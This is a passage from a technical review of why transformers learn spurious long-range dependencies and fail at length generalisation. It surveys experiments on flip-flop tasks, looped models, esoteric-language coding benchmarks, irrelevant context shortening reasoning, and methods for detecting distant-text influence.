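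The same team, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, then tested an even simpler ability. In flip-flop language modelling, a string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction "w" writes the bit to memory, "i" means ignore it, and "r" asks for the most recently written bit. For example:

w 1, i 0, w 0, i 1, i 1, r ?

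The correct answer is 0, the bit stored by the second write. A model that copies the nearest bit, the most common bit or the first written bit would answer 1.

All the strings had 512 tokens, or 256 instructions with their bits. Only the mix of instructions differed between training and testing:

| Strings | Write | Read | Ignore | Chance of no write in 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.003% |
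| Sparse test | 1% | 1% | 98% | 37% |
| Dense test | 45% | 45% | 10% | Almost zero |

A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with one-twentieth of the training data used for the transformers. The transformers seemed to have learned the task perfectly when tested on strings like those in training, but they made scattered errors on both the sparse and the dense strings. Their error rate varied widely between runs of the same model, and even between points in one run.

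Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy. Larger models and more training on the original mix helped somewhat, and some training techniques reduced errors by a factor of ten or more, but none of these reliably removed the errors on both tests. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked far better. It was the only remedy that removed every error, though it did so in only 6 of 25 runs. Transformers can therefore learn the task from suitable data, but this result is not evidence of better generalisation, because the test strings were no longer unfamiliar.

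One likely cause is diluted attention. Suppose the correct write scores g points higher than each of n distractors. Its share of the attention is then

eᵍ / (eᵍ + n)

With g = 5, the correct write gets 88% of the attention among 20 distractors but only 23% among 500. This dilution doesn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually close. Models trained to focus their attention more sharply made fewer errors but sometimes focused on the wrong write. Unlike the parity models, these models may have learned roughly the right rule but applied it imprecisely.

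The task resembles the problem Han and colleagues describe, because distant, irrelevant tokens affect a prediction. But every model was trained on strings of the same length, so the experiment cannot show whether longer training windows cause such errors. The parity experiment has the same limitation.

Liu and colleagues also gave flip-flop problems, written as ordinary text, to language models with around 10 billion parameters. The models could solve the problems but made occasional errors, more often as the text got longer. The researchers suggested that similar lapses cause some reasoning errors in large models, but did not test this.

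### Separate solutions for different lengths

More recent work has examined why transformers fail on longer sequences. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much learning at one length helps a model at another. They found the smallest number of examples Nₙ that a model needed to learn a task at a single length n, and the number N_joint that it needed to learn all lengths up to L together. The sharing factor is

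κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

If nine separate models, one for each length, need 900 examples in total and a single model for all nine lengths needs 300, then κ is 3. A value near 1 means that training on one length hardly helps with the others.

For addition modulo 5 with 2 to 10 numbers, transformers had values close to or below 1 in every training format. Recurrent networks had much higher values when trained to give only the final answer or a running total after each number. The models with high values were also the ones that handled sequences longer than any in training. This suggests that these models had learned one reusable step, while the transformers had learned largely separate solutions.

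Writing out the steps did not solve the problem here either. When transformers wrote all the running totals after reading the input, they needed less data than in the other formats, but κ was only 0.28, meaning that one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. Recurrent networks also failed on longer sequences in this format, probably because they had to remember the whole input before writing anything.

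The lack of sharing means that transformers need more training examples even for familiar lengths. For parity with strings of up to 10 bits and only the final answer as a target, a transformer needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of all such strings, while an LSTM needed 21. With strings of up to 20 bits, the transformer did not learn the task. The transformers in the 2022 experiments learned parity on much longer strings, but they had received the correct state after every bit. Ebrahimi and colleagues based their results on more than 200,000 training runs, all on artificial tasks, and leave open whether the pattern extends to realistic ones.

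### Changes to attention

Several newer designs partly fix these failures. Standard attention gives every token at least a little weight, so many irrelevant tokens can together outweigh a relevant one. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) used a method that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. They trained small transformers on 64-token sequences to look up values paired with given keys. On sequences of about 65,000 tokens, their method scored 95.3% and standard attention scored 3.0%.

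This largely solves dilution for lookup tasks. But when the same kind of model had to sort tokens, accuracy fell to 79.7% at four times the training length and to zero at eight times. Sorting requires comparing many tokens with one another, so ignoring irrelevant ones is not enough.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) tests a new way of encoding position on the flip-flop task. With the usual rotary encoding, the effect of position on the match between two tokens depends only on the distance between them. With the new method, it also depends on the tokens in between, so a recent write can change how strongly the model attends to an older one. In one-layer models, the error rate on sparse strings was 40.3% with rotary encoding and 0.0001% with the new method. The rotary model also made errors on 6.9% of cases like those in training, so it was a much weaker baseline than the six-layer transformers of 2023.

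The method also helped language models with 760 million parameters, trained on 4,096-token texts. On a set of long-context tests at 16,000 tokens, the models averaged 18.7% with the new encoding and zero with the rotary one. The models with the new encoding still failed most of these tests.

### Repeating the same layers

Another approach gives a transformer more steps by running the same layers repeatedly. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared such a looped model with an ordinary seven-layer transformer. Both had to track five coloured balls as pairs of owners swapped them. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each model placed all five balls correctly.

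| Number of swaps | Looped model | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10, as in training | 100 | 100 |
| 11–19 | 90.6 | 28.1 |
| 20–40 | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The looped model and the ordinary transformer perform about the same on familiar problems but very differently on slightly longer ones. On 20 to 40 swaps, a larger looped model scored 35.1%, while a larger ordinary transformer scored zero. Even the best looped models scored close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps.

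Looping alone was not enough for models to generalize beyond the training distribution. In the results above, a single token represented each swap, and the models had no explicit position encoding. When several tokens described each swap and the model used absolute positions, the looped model still scored 100% on familiar problems but only 0.3% on problems with 11 to 19 swaps.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, got much further by specifying what each loop should do. They modified Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, so that its middle layers could repeat, and trained the first loop to give the state after one move, the second to give the state after two, and so on. They also rescaled the internal signals after every loop to keep their size from drifting. After training on problems with at most 32 moves, the model gave the full arrangement of five items correctly in 95.5%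 of problems with 512 moves, averaged over six runs that varied considerably.

The same language model, trained to write out every state as text, scored 0.8% at that length, no better than guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. In related tests, removing the rescaling limited the looped model to about twice the training length, and training it only on final answers limited it to at most eight times. Much of the success therefore came from specifying which intermediate steps the model should compute. A variant that used its own answers to shorter problems as the intermediate targets still reached 85% on questions about one item at 16 times the training length.

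Increasing model size did not provide the same benefit. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on up to 16 moves, and all of them scored close to chance on 256 moves. These models had to answer in a single pass, so the result does not show how large models perform when they can reason at length before answering.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that looped models do little to correct small errors, which persist and accumulate at extreme lengths. It also reports that a looped model can answer long problems correctly without passing through the intended intermediate states, particularly when the task allows a shortcut that discards some information. A correct answer on a longer problem is better evidence that a model learned the intended algorithm than a correct answer on a familiar one, but it still doesn't show which algorithm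 the model used. For example, a model that finds parity by looking up the number of ones in a complete table of counts up to 1,000 would pass every test on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

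## Are the reasoning failures of large language models caused by such shortcuts?

In the small tasks, researchers chose the correct algorithm and generated the training data themselves. With a large language model, they rarely know what procedure it uses or everything it was trained on, so a wrong answer is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. Several tests since 2025 show large models failing at tasks that seem easy, but none shows that a dependency learned from distant tokens caused a failure.

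### Simple programs in two obscure languages

Han and colleagues asked six models to write short programs in Brainfuck and Befunge, two languages invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower a cell's number by one, read or print a character, and repeat a block of code. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that the computer can move through in any direction. Each prompt explained the full rules of the language and included worked examples.

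The tasks are easy in Python, so a failure was meant to show that a model could not apply a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar setting. The table gives the percentage of correct programs. The ranges cover different models and, for printing, prompts with one, four or ten examples.

| Task | OpenAI's o1 | Five other models |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word | 64–71 | 1–13 |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 95 | 0–9 |
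| Brainfuck: sort five items | 1 | 0 |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 70–93 | 8–100 |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0 | 0–2 |
| Befunge: compute a factorial | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues report averages of about 12% for Brainfuck and 29% for Befunge. Without o1, the Brainfuck average drops to about 3%. The Befunge average matches the table only if printing counts once, in the condition with ten examples. Counting all three printing conditions gives 43%.

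The scores seem to depend on how much low-level work each program needs. In Brainfuck, `,.` reads a character and prints it, so repeating those two symbols five times completes the copying task. To print "hi", a program has to raise a cell to 104, the code for "h", and then add one for "i". Sorting is much harder because Brainfuck has no command that compares two numbers. In Befunge, the program can contain the letters themselves, as in `"ih",,@`. Even the smallest Llama model printed words correctly in Befunge 72% of the time after ten examples. Befunge is also unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low scores for printing in Brainfuck.

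Tokenisation could also contribute, since a tokeniser may merge several plus signs into one token and make them harder to count. A lack of similar training examples could contribute too. The test does not control for any of these explanations, and it does not identify a misleading token at any distance.

### What current models can do

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) ran a larger version of the test with 80 problems, five obscure languages and newer models. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in the obscure languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after revising its programs up to five times in response to errors. Every problem solved in these languages came from the easiest quarter, and adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

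The same model did far better as an agent. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could save files, run programs as often as they liked, and submit each solution to hidden tests up to three times. The table compares the percentages of problems solved, with GPT-5.4's best result from any of the earlier prompting methods in the first column.

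| Language | GPT-5.4, prompts only | GPT-5.4, agent | Claude Opus 4.6, agent | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 2.5 |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python.

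Weaker agents needed more than written advice to use a generator. With that advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, but a small library of helper code, which contained no solutions to the test problems, raised its score to 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

These results change what the original test can show. GPT-5.4 understood the algorithms and could use them in an unfamiliar language when it could run code and build its own tools. A human programmer would probably also write a program to generate the code. But the strongest agents still failed most Brainfuck problems when they had to write the code directly, so Han and colleagues were right that some ability doesn't transfer easily. An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* said that high scores on standard benchmarks increasingly came from "memorization rather than genuine reasoning",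 but the revised abstract drops this wording.

The agents date from early 2026, so the best models now would probably score higher. Sharma and colleagues note that they could not inspect the strongest agents' training data, which may have included these languages.

### Lack of practice or interference from old habits?

Sharma and Chopra argue that the models mainly lacked training examples. GitHub has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck. Their own counts don't fully support this explanation, because Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace (86 versus 125), yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace.

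In the programming language Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Sharma and Chopra checked that current tokenisers can represent these characters correctly. The models still added visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. They seem to have followed a habit from ordinary code and conversation instead of the instruction. This resembles a shortcut, but not one that depends on a distant token.

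Practice matters more in studies of other rare programming languages. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), none of the models tested on 100 tasks wrote a valid program in Form, a language for symbolic algebra, without documentation. Some models did better, still without documentation, on self-contained problems closer to ordinary symbolic programming. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports that further training on a language with almost no public code sharply reduced syntax errors and helped more than putting examples in the prompt.

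Fine-tuning may teach a model the syntax of a language faster than it teaches the model to solve problems in that language. In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented a small language, PyLang, that no model could have seen before. Fine-tuned Qwen3 models quickly learned its syntax but still solved problems better in Python.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses a design that could help show whether a model fails because symbols are unfamiliar or because their old meanings interfere. In one condition, familiar symbols have new meanings, so "+" stands for subtraction. In another, new symbols replace the familiar ones but the rules stay the same. If a model makes more errors when "+" means subtraction than when an unknown symbol does, its old association with "+" is interfering. If both conditions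 are equally hard, unfamiliarity is the simpler explanation.

### Evidence that models share algorithms across languages

Han and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason in ways tied to particular forms of expression. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against a strong version of this claim. The researchers looked for an internal representation of what a program computes that does not depend on the programming language.

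Suppose a prompt asks for a Haskell program that adds the digits of a number. The researchers record a model's internal signals for prompts that ask for the sum in several other languages, and for prompts that ask for the product in those languages. They subtract the sum signals from the product signals, average the differences, and add the result to the signals for the Haskell prompt. If the model represents the calculation separately from the language, it should now write Haskell code that multiplies the digits.

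This kind of change generally worked in three recent transformer models and a recurrent one. It also worked when the original prompt named neither a language nor a calculation and the researchers supplied both through the internal signals. It did not work in Pythia, an older model with little training on code. In another test, models fine-tuned on one invented algorithm in Python could sometimes write it in other languages.

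The main tests used only four tasks, all of which the models could already solve. Christensen and colleagues also found that the models did not fully separate the algorithm from the programming language. When they took the signals for an iterative method from Haskell prompts and added them to a Java prompt, the resulting Java program had a Haskell-like style. So these models share algorithms across languages, but some details of the original language can transfer too.

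### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a learned shortcut more clearly in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples of facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. For instance, facts about countries used the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

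The researchers then tested the models with the usual pattern for each kind of fact and with a pattern from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, or paraphrased the sentence. Scores are percentages for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2.

| Model size | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject | Usual pattern with antonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
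| 1 billion parameters | 93 | 42 | 90 | 53 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 51 | 90 | 75 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 40 | 93 | 84 |

The models gave the original answer almost as often after antonyms reversed the sentence's meaning. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but they still lost 41 to 54 percentage points when the pattern came from another subject. The experiment therefore shows that pretrained language models learned an unreliable link and failed when it changed.

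Part of the drop may come from ambiguous questions. Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the sentences neutral, so "is associated with" could refer to a person's birthplace or occupation. The sentence pattern may then be the only clue to which fact the question is about. If so, the pattern is useful information, and a model cannot determine which answer the researchers want once the pattern changes.

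They also tested models to which they had not added such a link. At judging the mood of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% when synonyms replaced words in a familiar pattern and 48% with a pattern from another subject. The results for Meta's Llama-4-Maverick were less consistent. It scored 33% both times in the same comparison, and 84% and 81% on a task about logical relations between sentences.

Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and meaning are hard to separate completely. Their method for testing finished models also requires some knowledge of the training datasets, and it uses a model's performance to infer which patterns were familiar. The fine-tuning experiment is also limited as evidence about long contexts, because its prompts were single sentences, which kept the link short, and its task was to recall facts.

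### Irrelevant text can shorten reasoning

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested whether distant text unrelated to a problem affects reasoning about it. They gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
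|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |

Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy much. The largest reduction, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. In a closer study of two models on 30 mathematics problems, most of the drop in accuracy came from the medium and hard problems.

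The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found no sign that the Shakespeare text had confused the models about the task. At most, the models briefly remarked that it was irrelevant. In Qwen3-32B, the first possible answer appeared about 12% sooner, and the part after it, where the model would normally check its work, was 36% shorter.

To isolate the effect of the added text, they then took reasoning that was almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and let the model continue from identical partial reasoning with different amounts of Shakespeare before the problem. The model finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. Its reported confidence in the same partial solution was also higher when the irrelevant text was present.

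This is good evidence that distant text influences a large model's reasoning when it should not, but it does not establish that long pretraining contexts are the cause. Rodionov and colleagues compared several versions of OLMo 3 on easier mathematics problems. After irrelevant text, the version without a separate reasoning stage wrote longer answers, while all three versions trained to reason at length wrote shorter ones. The shortening may therefore begin when developers train a model to reason. Qwen3.5-27B complicates this account, because its answers became 19% shorter even with its reasoning mode switched off.

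A spurious dependency could still be involved. If nearly all the examples of long reasoning follow a short prompt, a model might learn to reason at length only after short prompts. Rodionov and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning one OLMo 3 model on examples that often began with irrelevant text. Before the fine-tuning, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, the same text shortened it only from 2,869 to 2,806. The loss in accuracy shrank less, from 3.1 percentage points to 2.3. The training data therefore seem to explain most of the change in length but less of the loss in accuracy. The researchers used artificial contexts and did not identify the mechanism inside the model.

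### Misleading text or a difficult search?

The length of an input, misleading content in it, and the amount of work the task requires can each lower a model's performance. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varied these factors partly independently. In one task, a model was given a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, totaling about 128,000 tokens, and had to find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order.

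The researchers added eight decoys, each with one pair of neighbouring words in the wrong order, such as "apple, cedar, birch, maple, olive". They either scattered the decoys through the list or placed them near the correct answer. They also ran a version with words from real documents, where the correct sequence had six to ten words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Decoys | Opus 4.6, random strings | GPT-5.4, random strings | Opus 4.6, real documents | GPT-5.4, real documents |
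|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 62 | 61 | 36 |
| Scattered | 1 | 0 | 49 | 36 |
| Clustered near the answer | 98 | 70 | 93 | 68 |

The length was about the same in all three conditions, so length alone cannot explain the collapse with scattered decoys. In a shuffled list, about one in 60 sequences of five words is in order except for one inner pair, so a list of 26,000 words should already contain several hundred such near misses. It is unclear why adding eight decoys would matter so much, unless they differ from the accidental near misses in some other way. Scattered decoys had a much smaller effect in real documents.

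Many failures also occurred because the models reached the limit of 16,000 output tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 found the sequence in the original list 92% of the time. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, so that 60,000 of them fitted in the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 10%. The new list contained no added decoys, but it required more searching.

The decoys mislead because they resemble the correct answer under the rules of the task. The experiment does not test whether the models learned spurious dependencies during training, and a model without any might still do poorly on it.

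### What solved mathematical problems show

Models that began with next-token training have solved problems that nobody had solved before, which they should not be able to do if that training had left them able to reason only about familiar problems. Sharma and Chopra cite a test of a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By January 2026, the system had produced five apparently new solutions and found eight existing ones that the database had missed. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported on 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an OpenAI model and released by the company.

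This rules out the strongest reading of Han and colleagues' argument, in which such training prevents reasoning that transfers to new problems, but not a weaker version. An open conjecture is a new problem, but its terms and methods may be familiar from thousands of papers. The programming tests use familiar problems in an unfamiliar notation, and a model could be good at one kind of task and bad at the other. Developers also commonly train models with rewards after pretraining, so the successes do not show what next-token training achieves by itself.

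Mathematics also has an unusually reliable way to catch errors. A system can try many arguments and discard those that fail a check, so shortcuts that often give wrong answers may do little damage. The coding agents similarly benefited from being able to run their programs. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Uncaught shortcuts could contribute to that gap, but it could also arise because models are easier to train on tasks with clear answers.

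### An experiment that could connect the links

Sharma and Chopra suggest testing the effect of scarce data by inventing a programming language and varying how often it appears in a model's training data. A similar design could test the effect of long contexts.

Suppose each training document begins with a project name and, about 10,000 tokens later, gives a program in the invented language followed by the program's output. The project name predicts the last digit of the output in one version of the data and is random in the other. Researchers would train four models, one on each version with a 2,000-token window and one on each with a 16,000-token window.

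Only the model with the long window and predictive names could use the false clue. If the hypothesis is correct, that model should do worst on unfamiliar programs from new projects, and changing only the project name should change its answers. Further training with random names should then remove most of its disadvantage. The long-window model trained on random names controls for the other effects of a longer window.

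Christensen and colleagues have already varied the attention window in a small experiment, although for a different purpose. They trained two kinds of toy transformer on an artificial language task. One could attend to only eight positions and the other to the full sequence, and both reached about the same loss. When the researchers changed the models' internal signals to specify a new combination of function and language, the short-window models produced it in 99% of trials and the full-sequence models in 9%.

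This does not prove that short windows produce more reusable reasoning. The researchers changed the intermediate positions, which the short-window models had to use to pass information along. As Christensen and colleagues point out, the full-attention models may have stored equally reusable information elsewhere. A test of the hypothesis therefore has to measure performance on unfamiliar problems as well as internal signals.

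An experiment with an invented language would show that the full chain can occur, but not that it explains failures in existing models. To test whether it does, researchers could start with a reasoning failure in a model whose training data are public, such as OLMo. They would look for a distant token that changes the wrong answer when replaced, and check whether that token and that answer often occur together in the training documents. They would then retrain the model on the same data with only that correlation removed, and see whether the failure disappears.

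## How can spurious dependencies be detected and removed?

Researchers can find out whether a model uses distant text by taking that text away. In the truncation test, they measure the loss on a token once with a long context and once with only the most recent part of it. The difference is the token's gain from the distant text:

gain(xₜ) = log P(xₜ | long context) − log P(xₜ | short context)

A gain of 0.69 means the distant text doubled the probability of the true token, and a negative gain means the distant text lowered it. The test works on any text because nobody has to decide beforehand which earlier words are relevant. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a genuine dependency from a spurious one.

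### Which tokens gain from distant text

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the test early on in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* They ran three open models with very long context windows on six books, repeatedly doubling the context from 2,000 tokens to 64,000. For one model, Yi-6B-200K, the average loss fell only from 2.105 to 2.015 over all five doublings. The first doubling raised the probability of the actual next token in 52.6% of cases and lowered it in 43.7%.

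Nouns and adjectives gained most, while grammatical words such as prepositions gained little. When the tokeniser split a word into pieces, the first piece usually gained more than the later ones. The more often the added text contained the five-token phrase ending in the target token, the more that token tended to gain, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. So some of the benefit of a long context probably comes from copying, as with the page of repeated sums in the first section.

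Most predictions need little distant text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently, then looked for the shortest context that was still enough to predict them this way. They started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the context until the true token led the next candidate by at least 20 percentage points. For 75–80% of the tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in documents of about 7,000 tokens. This share excludes predictions that the models got wrong. Many more predictions needed a large part of the text under another criterion, which required the short context to give nearly the same probabilities as the full text for all likely next tokens.

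Vakilian and colleagues turned this second criterion into a detector. It compares the model's next-token probabilities given the last 32 tokens with those given the full text, and flags the prediction if the two sets differ enough. The detector doesn't require the true next token, so developers can use it while a model writes. But a flag means only that distant text changed the prediction, and that change may be appropriate.

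### When models learn to use distant text

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models changed with context length. On web pages, the loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poems, it seemed to level off. They also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model at regular intervals as they trained it. Its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly.

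*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed individual tokens through training. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, dropped within a short period and then stayed flat again. The drop came later for tokens that needed more context, with the context needed defined as the shortest that gave 90% of the model's full-context performance. This trend continued steadily up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. Distance may not be the only reason, because the drop also came later for rare tokens, and words that depend on a distant passage may often be rare.

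These measurements bear on the learning link because they indicate that models learn long-range dependencies late in training, but they don't show whether those dependencies are genuine or spurious. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text from the same source as the training text, so a late drop could come from learning either a detail of a plot or a quirk of one website.

Distant text can also help prediction without any direct link between particular words. Scheibner and colleagues point out that two distant parts of a text may be correlated because something else influences both. A page about chess has chess terms at the top and bottom, and the early ones help predict the later ones by revealing the topic. Replacing one early chess term with another would then change the predictions very little. Scheibner and colleagues treat the continued fall in loss as evidence for direct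 links over long distances, but they do not rule out a shared topic as the cause.

### Why a lower loss does not make a link genuine

The worksheets from the first section can show what the truncation test misses. Suppose the last problem on every sheet is "x + 5 =", and a line at the top gives the sheet's letter and the value of x. On the training site, x is always 7 on B sheets, so the answer is always 12. On A sheets, the answer is equally likely to be any of 20 numbers.

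Two models have learned different rules from these sheets. The adding model finds x and adds 5. The header model predicts 12 on every B sheet and gives each of the 20 numbers equal probability on other sheets. The table shows the probability that each model assigns to 12.

| Line at the top | Correct answer | Adding model | Header model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet B, x = 7 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Line removed | 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
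| Sheet A, x = 7 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sheet B, x = 3 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.90 |

The truncation test compares the top two rows. Both models have a gain of ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, so the test does not distinguish them. The bottom two rows are interventions, in which a researcher edits only one distant token. Changing the letter causes only the header model to answer incorrectly. When the researcher changes x, the adding model gives the new correct answer, but the header model still answers 12.

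The adding model's prediction also changes in the last row, as it should. A changed prediction therefore doesn't prove that a dependency is spurious, and the researcher has to know the correct answer after the edit. Researchers knew the correct answer when they forced the first node in the path-star task, as did Uzunoglu and colleagues when they gave models documents that supported a wrong answer. In ordinary prose, researchers often can't determine what the next word should be after an edit.

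Researchers can also repeat the truncation test on a different source. Suppose the B sheets on a second site end in any of the 20 numbers equally often. The adding model still gains 2.89 from the line at the top. The header model now has an average loss of 3.00 without the line and 4.99 with it, because it still assigns a high probability to 12. Its gain has fallen from 2.89 to −1.99, which exposes the false link. This test needs no edited text, but it requires a source in which the link fails, and that may be hard to find if researchers don't yet know what the link is.

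### Influential words are often the necessary ones

Interventions on real models confirm that strong influence is a poor sign of a spurious link. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted each word of a prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original response. They then suppressed a single word by setting to zero the internal signals passed from its position to later tokens, which left the other words' positions unchanged, and had the model answer again.

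The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on school mathematics problems.

| Suppressed word | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3 |
| A random candidate | 73.5 |
| The most influential | 44.2 |
| The most influential that the model judged irrelevant | 81.2 |

The most influential word was probably often a number that the problem required. Suppressing an influential word helped only when the model had judged that word irrelevant. The model was told that numbers are almost always necessary and that common grammatical words are almost always filler. It mostly chose connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. Suppressing a fixed list of grammatical words raised accuracy to only 75.8%, so choosing the word for each problem accounted for more than half of the improvement.

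The same model gained 5.5 percentage points instead of 8.9 when the researchers sampled five answers to each of 300 problems, and the three larger models gained only 1.1 to 1.5 points on average over five benchmarks. Deleting a word such as "and" can also make a sentence ungrammatical, and a model may react to that rather than to the missing word. The experiment gives good evidence that apparently irrelevant words can affect reasoning, but it used short prompts and did not trace the words' influence back to a correlation in the training data.

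A useful control for such experiments is to remove something else of the same size. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), researchers removed the internal signals for distracting letters in a memory test. This improved the models' ability to tell the target from the distractors by a median of 0.60 on a standard scale. Removing an equally large random part of the signals changed the score by −0.03, and removing the target letter lowered it by 1.54. The improvement therefore depended on which signals the researchers removed.

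### EntropyLong: building texts with useful distant links

Detection also matters when developers assemble training data, because long sequences packed with short documents may contain few useful links between distant parts. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EntropyLong*, choose which documents to join by measuring a model's uncertainty. They use entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads probability over more candidates:

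H = −Σᵥ P(v) log₂ P(v)

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. The method has four steps:

1. **Find uncertain tokens.** The model reads a document, and the program marks every position where the entropy is more than two standard deviations above the document's average.
2. **Retrieve other text.** For each marked position, a search system takes the 16 words on either side and finds the 32 most similar passages in a collection of over a billion documents.
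3. **Check the passages.** The program places each passage before the document and measures the entropy at the marked position again. It keeps the passage with the largest reduction, provided that this is more than 40%. A position with 5 bits of entropy would have to fall below 3.
4. **Train on the result.** The program shuffles the passages it has kept, puts them in front of the document, and trains the model on the combined text.

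Jia and colleagues built 4 billion tokens of such data, in sequences of about 128,000 tokens, and trained Llama-3-8B on them. They compared the resulting model with models trained on data from two earlier methods, Quest, which joins similar documents, and NExtLong, which places distracting passages between related ones. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tests in which models have to find or track items in long texts.

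| Training data | Average, 8K to 128K tokens | At 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quest | 80.53 | 60.11 |
| NExtLong | 85.22 | 77.99 |
| EntropyLong without the check | 85.82 | 79.47 |
| EntropyLong | 87.37 | 81.26 |

The check added about 1.6 points on average. With a weaker check that required a reduction of only 20%, the score was 85.45, slightly lower than with no check. Jia and colleagues report one score for each version, so chance could explain some of these differences. Performance on short tasks was nearly the same as the original Llama model's.

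### Can the uncertainty check exclude spurious links?

Jia and colleagues' check removes passages that have no effect on the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy. They say that it "filters out spurious correlations", but entropy depends only on how the model spreads probability across tokens, not on whether the most likely token is the true one.

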